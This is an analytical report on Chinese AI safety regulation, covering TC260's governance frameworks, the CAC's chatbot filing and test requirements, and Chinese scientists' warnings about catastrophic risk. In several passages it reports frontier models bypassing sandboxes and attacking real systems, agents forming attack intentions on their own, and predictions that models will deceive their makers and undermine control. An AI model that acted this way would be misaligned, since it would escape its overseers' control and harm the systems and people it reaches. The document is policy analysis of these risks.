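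Cyberattack has changed more than any other item on the list. In 2024 the list covered people using AI to find software flaws, crack passwords and write phishing emails. By 2026 TC260 had given AI's effect on cybersecurity its own category, with three entries: attack skills spread to people who can only give orders in plain language, defences built on fixed rules fall behind, and agents attack on their own initiative. In the last case, an agent with a legitimate task may 自发生成网络攻击意图 ("spontaneously form an intention to attack"), and TC260 thinks the result could be a large-scale incident without warning. The category therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, since the same hacking skills could be used by a criminal or by an agent that nobody told to attack.

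Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, made the same point in a speech on 1 September, two weeks before edition 3.0 appeared. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a different version of the Reuters report, says she asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed test environments), get round safety boundaries and attack real production systems. Her remarks are not binding, but they match the boxed note closely enough to suggest that this was by then the CAC's settled view, not just the drafters'.

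State Security Minister Chen Yixin doesn't share that emphasis. He published an article on AI in the magazine *中国网信* the day before the framework came out. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists his six main risks: threats to political security, cyberattack, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control isn't among them. On cyberattack, Chen is alarmed that foreign actors could use American models such as Anthropic's Mythos to attack China's critical infrastructure cheaply, whereas the CAC warns that the model itself may be responsible.

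TC260 first advocated open models but later gave them a mixed assessment. Edition 1.0 recommended open-source release as a way to keep the supply chain diverse, but noted that flaws in a base model pass to everything built on it. Sheehan and Singer consider edition 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they found its countermeasure, a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. Edition 3.0 says that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't repair every copy. The same entry also criticises closed models, because their makers set the safety rules alone and leave outsiders little chance to check them. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reprints an interview from state television, reports that edition 3.0 also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models.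 At least as the interviewer describes them, these prohibitions apply to the people who download and use a model, not to the decision to publish it.

Two passages in edition 3.0 fit poorly with its talk of human survival. The paragraph that promises norms on catastrophic risk also calls innovation in AI the 第一要务 ("first priority"). And among the inherent safety risks of AI, TC260 lists "certain countries" using export controls and other coercive measures to cut off supplies of chips and software. Both passages were already in edition 1.0. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reasonably concludes from the second passage that AI risk in American debate means technology escaping human control, while in China it also means technology escaping the order of state and society, with American export controls as one of the causes. Advice to Chinese developers on making AI safe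 therefore includes advice to rely less on American chips.

### Who has to obey

In the same television interview, Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that edition 3.0 of the framework is non-mandatory guidance, but that regulators can use it as a "ruler" (尺子) when they judge a company. He said that following it will also earn a company more trust from customers. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carries a shorter version of the interview. The framework's use by regulators may matter more than customer trust, since a Chinese firm depends on the CAC's goodwill to launch its next service.

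Other state documents vary in whom they address, but hardly any contains a penalty for letting an AI system run out of control.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Developers, providers, users and agencies | None |
| National emergency plan, revised February 2025 | Officials at all levels | None for AI companies |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Binds network operators; the AI clause addresses the state | Fines elsewhere in the law, none in the AI clause |
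| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Foreign governments | None |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Developers, users and officials | None of its own |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet passed | Not applicable |

The national emergency plan includes AI among the hazards officials must prepare for. This matters mainly because local governments can't then disclaim responsibility for an AI emergency. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but it places no obligations on companies. Other parts of the law do, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest security failures. These would presumably apply to a company whose agents disabled a power station, regardless of what its engineers had intended.

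The white paper on arms control treats AI as a military matter and repeats China's position that weapons should stay under human control. It states China's policy to other countries and imposes no new duties on anyone in China. Chinese diplomats have maintained that position. The Straits Times reported that Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments in September 2026 to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race.

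The most practical of these texts on loss of control is the policy on AI agents, which the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued on 8 May 2026. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Developers should get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. The Standard describes these provisions as "rules" that "require" developers to act, which slightly overstates their force. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a commentary by practising lawyers, classes the text as a policy document that shows where regulators are heading.

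The lawyers don't conclude that companies may ignore it. They go through the ways an agent can go wrong and find existing liabilities for each, under cybersecurity and data law, contract and tort. In one of their examples, a customer service agent is meant only to look up orders, but its permissions are too wide and it starts issuing refunds. A court or regulator might then find that the company had failed to set reasonable limits. The May policy could help settle what "reasonable" means, much as Wen expects the framework to do.

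A comprehensive AI law could replace such indirect pressure with explicit duties, but there is still no sign of when it will come. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, which is modest progress three years after the government first announced plans for a law.

### From paper to rule

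Critics can fairly ask whether the frameworks are only rhetoric, perhaps written for foreigners. Each edition has an official English translation, and the Foreign Ministry cites the frameworks in public. On 15 September 2026, journalists asked the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun about American researchers' warnings of human extinction, and he pointed to edition 3.0, released the day before. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as adding that China must promptly strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control".

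Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that edition 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, and their reasons also apply to edition 3.0. TC260 released both during the national Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, the drafters of edition 3.0 came from two of the CAC's technical bodies, as well as from research institutes and companies. These are the sort of people who later write standards. The best evidence is what has happened to particular risks, and the results are uneven.

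One risk that edition 1.0 of the framework described in September 2024 was unlabelled AI content, which people might not recognise as machine-made. TC260 therefore asked for standards on "explicit and implicit labels", meaning marks that users see and marks hidden in the file. In January 2025 it published a draft list of the standards it would need to carry out the framework. By October 2025, about a year after edition 1.0, some of the labelling standards were final and in force, according to Sheehan and Singer. Providers must now label AI content, and the authorities can use existing laws to punish those who don't.

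The framework was not the only cause of all this. China's rules on deepfakes had required labels since 2023, and the CAC published its draft labelling rule within a week of edition 1.0, so officials must have been working on both at once. The case shows that a risk in the framework can quickly become the subject of a binding rule when the CAC already wanted to regulate it.

Loss of control has advanced less far in state documents, and its treatment has changed. Edition 1.0 described AI seizing power from humans. Edition 2.0 turned this concern into a principle, and the policy on agents then treated loss of control as an operational fault that developers should be able to block and reverse. China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would be the first of these documents to bind companies directly. The measures for handling operational faults overlap a good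 deal with those for preventing catastrophic loss of control. According to OhmyNews, an appendix to edition 3.0 asks operators to give each agent an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, to have a person approve risky actions, and to revoke the agent's credentials and clear away leftover processes when it retires. The commentary compares this to personnel management. The same controls could stop an agent from copying itself to another server, though TC260's boxed note describes models that have got round such controls.

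The frameworks also contain a scale for deciding which systems need the most care. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Ten days after edition 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scale into a formal standard, and edition 3.0 keeps the same criteria. Two of the three criteria concern use, so the scale suits finished products better than models still in the laboratory. However, the break-outs that TC260 describes in 2026 happened during tests.

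Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, admits that there are gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the radio network's website, he says that China urgently needs regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

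Policy on weapons misuse has made the least progress, although the danger is easier to define than loss of control. The first draft of the national standard for generative AI had already dropped the subject, and editions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework offer much the same advice about training data. Edition 1.0 also proposed that the state register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a threshold, and require safeguards throughout their life. Such a register would cover a dangerous model because of its capabilities, even before anyone had decided what service to build on it, whereas China's binding rules are still based on the service offered.

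## How much of China's AI safety regulation concerns political content?

Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public must follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023. Article 4 sets out five duties. The first is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official creed, and to keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads obscenity. The other four are to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, respect people's rights, and make the service transparent and accurate.

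Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The phrase is broad enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. The criterion is a service's influence on the public rather than its model's capabilities, which shows what the drafters had in mind.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, sets out the details of the assessment. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T standards are recommended, but this one was written to support filing, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release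 models quickly.

### The thirty-one risks

Both versions list the same 31 risks, in five groups that follow the five duties of Article 4. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three. The last column gives the resulting minimum for each group.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
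|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong medical or financial information | 40 |

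These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to fill the other 870 or so.

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. The first group, which contains these three, also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, much of which Western platforms restrict too. The group's last two items, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, can be read to cover whatever the authorities dislike. Political content therefore makes up between a tenth and a quarter of the list, depending on what one counts. The first group accounts for about 35 per cent of the compulsory questions.

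The CAC probably takes politics more seriously than the numbers indicate. The pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined, with no minimum for any one of them. If a fifth of the questions came from the first group, a model could get half of those wrong and still pass the content test by answering the rest correctly, but the CAC would be very unlikely to let it launch.

None of the 31 risks concerns CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though a few could be stretched to include them. For example, a company might put a question about making nerve gas under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", but it doesn't have to. The item on terrorism covers only promoting it, not giving terrorists technical help. Outside the list, the standard has provisions for companies to check their models for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and take extra precautions in critical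 infrastructure. These are ordinary cybersecurity measures, though some would also be useful against more dangerous systems.

### A chatbot's way to the public

Before a Beijing start-up collects text to train a chatbot, it must sample each source and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. It must then filter everything it keeps. For the assessment, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which no more than 160 may fail. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, of which no more than 2 per cent may fail.

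Next the company tests the model on 1,000 questions from its bank. Staff mark the answers, and at least 900 must be free of all 31 risks. An automated check of the answers to 1,000 questions must reach the same rate. The test applies to the model's own output, before any outside filter changes it, so the company can't pass just by filtering out banned words.

There are also two refusal tests. The first uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, built around the 17 risks in the first two groups. The company draws 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 285. The second uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300 of these. A chatbot that refused all questions about Chinese politics would therefore fail,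 and the answers it gives must also pass the content test.

The start-up then writes a report which, under the 2024 document, marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. It can report that a requirement is not met if it explains how it plans to fix the problem. At least three responsible people sign, including the company's legal representative, though one person may sign in two capacities. TC260 lets the company carry out the whole assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

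The company files through the local cyberspace office. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing had completed filings for 216 models by February 2026. Nationally, the number of filed services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert lists 72 more for March and April. Another firm that builds a public app on the start-up's model generally only has to register the app with the local regulator.

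The start-up's duties continue after launch. It should update its list of at least 10,000 banned keywords every week and its test questions every month, and repeat the assessment after any important change to the model. If it finds that the chatbot has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model (for instance through further training), and tell the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. For serious violations, regulators can order the company to suspend the service.

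Foreign companies also file their AI services. *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's. Under the national standard, a phone running such a service must check the model's output against a keyword list, keep safety logs, and update the list when the phone goes online.

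### Models outside the rules

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as exempting both research and internal applications.

| What the developer does | Position under the 2023 measures |
|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the mainland public | Covered; must file if it can influence public opinion |
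| Sells public access through a programming interface | Covered on the same terms |
| Publishes weights without running a service | Apparently not covered |
| Uses the model only inside the company | Exempt |
| Serves only users abroad | Not covered |

The third row is the least certain. The measures don't mention weights, and their wording places the duties on whoever uses a model to serve the public. A company that downloads an open model and turns it into a chatbot therefore has to file, but the original developer may not have to. An older set of rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content, in force since January 2023, could reach further. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that these rules require "technical supporters" as well as service providers to file when the service can influence public opinion. A developer that supplies a model to such a service might well count as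 a technical supporter. It is less clear that someone who only posts weights online for anyone to download would.

Many developers release weights and also run a chatbot, so they file for the chatbot. The chatbot's safety training carries over to the published weights until someone removes it. The exemption for internal use leaves a larger gap. A company could give an untested model access to its own servers for months and would not have to file until it offered the model to the public.

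### Censorship and dangerous capabilities

Critics say that "AI safety" in China mostly means censorship, and the binding rules give this claim considerable support. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of these rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary concerns. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) describes how political requirements increasingly enter the design of AI systems. Consistent with this, the national standard tells companies to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of its quality during training. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that a draft companion standard on training data includes censoring criticism of party rule in its idea of safety.

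Some critics add that complying with these rules draws effort away from work on dangerous capabilities. This claim is harder to establish. The tests take a lot of work, and a model could pass all of them and still explain how to grow a pathogen. But engineers who no longer had to maintain keyword lists might use the time to release the next model sooner rather than to work on biosecurity.

A high refusal score does not show that a censored model is safer in other respects. A model might refuse 99 per cent of questions about separatism and still help with malware. The filing rules do not require tests of whether a model will help with weapons or hacking. Testers also do not have to disguise requests or persist after a refusal, which is how people often get round safeguards.

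The opposing argument is that China has already built much of what regulators elsewhere would like to have. Hundreds of services have been assessed before launch, and officials know who runs them and can demand technical information or order a suspension. They also use these powers. According to Merits & Tree's summary of a CAC announcement, a campaign that began in April 2026 had by early July dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, for offences such as failing to file a model or filtering content badly. The campaign also removed nine open-source datasets, so regulators do sometimes act against openly published material.

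The same announcement praised the developer MiniMax for blocking people who used AI to write viruses and phishing software. This is slight evidence that the systems companies built to catch forbidden opinions can also catch some dangerous requests. Both tasks require software that recognises what a user is asking and staff who can suspend an account. The campaign's second phase, however, returned to false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online commenters.

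Regulators have also widened the range of harms they cover. The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, largely concern emotional dependence, privacy and the protection of children and old people. According to Merits & Tree, a provider whose service causes harm can't reduce its liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour". A similar principle would be useful if an AI agent broke into somebody's network.

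It would be fairly easy to add a sixth group of risks, on weapons and hacking, to the standard's list, and every company would then have to write test questions about them. Making the system an effective check on frontier models would require further changes. A 90 per cent pass rate may be tolerable for rude or discriminatory remarks, but not for questions about nerve agents, where it would allow one useful answer in ten. Deception and self-replication happen over many steps, so officials could not measure them by marking single answers. Officials would also have to choose which models to test by their abilities rather than by their capacity for "social mobilization", which a specialised biology model with a few hundred expert users hardly has. They would have to test these models before companies used them internally.

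TC260 passed up its one chance so far to move in this direction when it left the 2024 document's warning about dangers such as deception and biological weapons out of both the first draft and the final version of the national standard. It may have thought that a vague instruction to "pay close attention" did not belong in a standard with pass marks, and it did include the same dangers in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Lack of expertise was probably not the reason, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models for dangerous abilities, helped to draft the 2024 document. The mandatory standard on agent safety that China is now drafting will give better evidence of its intentions, because agents' behaviour is much harder to reduce to a list of forbidden content.

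## Which Chinese scientists warn of catastrophe, and who disagrees?

Some of China's best-connected scientists have warned for years about the dangers that TC260 left out of its national standard. Andrew Yao, the bluntest of them, said at WAIC in July 2024 that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought this could happen either because of the nature of the machines or because people used them maliciously. Officials would find it hard to dismiss Yao. Singer and colleagues, who quote the speech, note that Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter and that his undergraduate class at Tsinghua supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups.

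Yao also gave a more specific reason for worry in 2025, when he said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a briefing by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. If he is right, developers can learn little from a model's good behaviour in a test about how it will behave afterwards.

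Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thinks AI could endanger humanity even before it becomes superintelligent. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, because people haven't found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance and directs the Beijing safety institute that opened in 2024.

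Xue Lan, a policy scholar, worries most about whether institutions can keep up with AI. He led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, which implies that even rival countries gain from sharing it. Zhang Ya-Qin, who belongs to the same circle, is a former president of the search company Baidu. He now works at Tsinghua and was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report in 2025.

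Zhou Bowen, who spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He complains that safety is currently advancing more slowly. Logogram points out that METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before. To help safety catch up, Zhou and his co-authors propose three layers of techniques. The lowest trains a model to behave roughly as people want, the middle one lets people intervene in its workings, and the highest has the model reflect on its own actions and values. Logogram finds the plan thin because some of the listed techniques are still research goals. But Zhou is spending money on the problem, and his laboratory does a large share of China's better safety research.

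Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has thought about superintelligence for longer than most of them. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain" from surpassing the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues identified three sources of danger in AGI: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram notes that the paper uses "consciousness" to mean an ability to learn in one place and something like evading human control in another. Huang now says the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, though his academy has produced little safety research.

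### Zheng Nanning's argument

The most interesting warning came from a newcomer to the subject. Zheng Nanning, the computer vision specialist who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, gave a keynote at WAIC three months later and devoted one slide to safety. He had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). On the basis of its summary, his argument runs roughly as follows:

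1. AI is becoming "intent-driven", which means that systems can understand goals, make plans and work with other AI agents.
2. AI already shows some capacity to improve itself.
3. Once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop more quickly.
4. Companies and countries gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI fast, and haste tends to weaken human oversight and people's ability to explain what a system does.
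5. Therefore AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

Later statements support the second premise. TC260 wrote of signs of self-improvement in September 2026, and Xue said in December that the process had already begun in the industry, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The fourth premise is about incentives, and few people in the industry would dispute it.

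The weak point in the argument is the step from rapid improvement to loss of control. A system could improve very quickly and still do what people ask. People would lose control only if the system also ended up with aims that differed from theirs and they failed to notice or correct this in time. Zheng's point about weakened oversight addresses the failure to correct, and Yao's prediction about deception would help explain the failure to notice. Neither explains why the aims would differ in the first place, which is what alignment researchers argue about.

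### The joint statements

Chinese scientists have put their names to a series of international texts since 2023. The last column below gives prominent examples, not full lists.

| Date | Text | What its supporters asked for | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A six-month halt to developing models larger than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Treating the risk as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Zeng Yi |
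| October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Red lines that no AI system should cross | Xue Lan |
| May 2024 | "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in *Science* | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin |
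| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Emergency preparedness and proof of safety from developers | Yao |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Verifiable red lines and research on AI that is safe by design | Yao, Xue, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo |

These texts are not binding, and signing some of them commits a person to very little. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly sign the 2023 statement, because it doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. The pause letter was more demanding, but people signed it for different reasons. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports that one signatory feared humanity had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew human imagination. Another wanted a better system for coordinating the development of language models across big companies, which is an ordinary concern of industrial policy.

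The IDAIS texts are better evidence of what their signatories believe, because the scientists meet for several days and draft them together. Yao is one of the main conveners. According to ChinaTalk, participants in the Beijing meeting drafted a statement on red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, or misleads its makers about what it can do. Earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, but at the Shanghai meeting the signatories wrote that some existing systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked frontier developers for assurance that their systems are safe. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, signed this statement even though his own company would have to provide that assurance.

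Campaigners outside China went further in the autumn of 2025. In September, the Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. In October, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. China's official press covered the idea. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development*, subtitled "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng discussed superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, the party's main newspaper.

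The joint work has continued. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a text linked to a scientific meeting in May 2026, lists Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, on its steering committee. All of them took part as individuals, so their involvement doesn't commit Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the government to anything.

### "Development is paramount"

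On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays about the dangerous pace of frontier AI, and both said their companies had slowed some of their work. Two days later, senior Chinese scientists responded at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the state on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He added that China should not hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

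However, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These are close to the systems Zheng fears. Gao therefore seems to accept that some AI could be dangerous enough to restrain, but he doesn't want to slow everything else because of it.

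Xue, who chaired the discussion, said the companies that build the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set for it. That is a problem for this position, because a rule aimed only at dangerous systems depends on someone identifying them before they do damage. If nobody can, regulators have to be careful with a wider range of models, and Gao's exception has to cover more of them. Xue didn't call for a slowdown either. DonanımHaber reports that he emphasized how models behave.

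Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute for AI strategy, objected to the source of the proposal as well as its content. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He sees AI as an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and cites civil aviation as evidence that strict safety rules can coexist with innovation. He also wants companies to be required to report incidents. The aviation comparison works well for faults that show up in small accidents, because investigators can learn from each crash before the next aircraft flies. It is less helpful if the first serious accident is irreversible, as Yao and Zheng fear.

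Discussing the purpose of AI governance in a July interview with the state newspaper Global Times, Gong had said that AI should benefit all humanity (Lin and Chen 2026, *From digital to embodied intelligence*). The interview concentrates on fairer development and the digital divide. For someone with these priorities, a slowdown would also do harm, because countries that are already behind would wait longer for AI's benefits.

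Other sceptics accept the risk but rank it low. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That ranking is reasonable when resources are limited, provided that preparations can be finished before the danger arrives.

### Doubts about the technology itself

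Zhang Bo, who helped found the study of AI in China at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks the problem is the technology itself, because deep learning, the method behind current models, produces systems that are fragile, hard to explain and hard to control. He wants a "third generation" of AI that combines deep learning with the explicit knowledge used in older systems. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

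At the time, Zhang dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. But he has warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He doesn't think better engineering can remove the problem completely, because intelligent machines need "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". Logogram mentions that he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in such warnings.

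Zhu Songchun, another prominent Chinese AI scientist, also objects to the dominant approach, but his concern seems to be that China will spend heavily on imitating the wrong technology. *‘Giving machines a heart’* (Cai, 2025) reports that Zhu urged China to seek theoretical and philosophical breakthroughs instead of following Western technical paths, and warned of "chaotic investment" in AI.

Some younger researchers expect superhuman AI soon but worry more about who will own it. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, published a widely shared blog post, parts of which Irene Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his own work within six months to a year, and says he keeps working on it because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He dreads a future in which a few companies keep the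 best AI for a tiny minority, and he particularly doesn't trust Anthropic with it. His remedy is to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, whereas someone worried about misuse would recommend almost the opposite.

### How many scientists agree?

The same few people keep signing the joint statements, and Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Fu Ying all work at Tsinghua. Organisers also tend to invite people who already share their concern. The lists of signatories therefore show that the worry is respectable at the top of Chinese science, but they provide very little evidence about the views of the thousands of researchers who have never been asked to sign.

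There is hardly any survey evidence on how Chinese scientists view catastrophic risk. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites a survey compiled by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in March 2023, in which most experts had negative attitudes towards the development of large language models. Jamestown takes this as a sign of scepticism about the technology. But the experts could have feared what the models might do or doubted that they were worth the money, and these views would lead to opposite predictions about catastrophe. The survey also predates every Chinese frontier model now in use.

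Speaking at a safety event doesn't prove that a scientist agrees with the warnings either. Gao spoke at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July 2024, alongside Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and Zeng. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts comment on safety partly to join a global class of farsighted scientists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. But it considers the warnings very unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because many of the scientists it covers made them in Chinese to purely Chinese audiences. Scientists also have a good deal of freedom to speak on questions where the party hasn't settled its view, but much less once it has.

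### From scientists to officials

The warnings have reached officials. Xue chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 ethical norms, which call for AI to remain under human control at all times. Premier Li Qiang made the same demand at WAIC in 2025, and Xi did so a year later. But Xi had already asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, so Xue's committee may have followed the leadership's position as much as it shaped it.

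Some borrowings are easier to trace. At WAIC in 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official from the state economic planner, cited Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, in the acknowledgments of TC260's second framework. In the third, TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of AI will exceed human foresight and control. Zheng had used very similar wording on a slide the year before, in 2025. Both could have taken the phrase from a wider discussion, but Zheng's argument now appears in a state document.

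There is much less evidence that scientists have changed what companies must do. Singer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the scientists behind CnAISDA might be influencing Xi. But they also thought the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, and they saw no sign yet of strict safety tests for Chinese frontier models. The national standard dropped the long-term risks, which also suggests that scientists have had limited influence on requirements for companies.

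Scientists who disagree with the warnings also have access to China's leaders. Gao gave the Politburo its lecture on AI in 2018, and Zheng gave the one in 2025. Xinhua published neither lecture, so outsiders can't tell whether Zheng warned the Politburo about self-improving AI before he warned the audience in Shanghai.

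## Do Chinese leaders, companies and scientists expect AGI?

Zheng's warning about self-improving AI is urgent only to people who think AI of roughly human ability is coming. An official who expects AI to remain a tool for factories and hospitals may still worry about an agent that deletes the wrong files, but has little reason to prepare for machines that outwit the people in charge of them.

The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 通用人工智能, can mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or merely "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that both translates and writes code. Use of the term therefore doesn't show which of these a speaker expects.

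### The leadership

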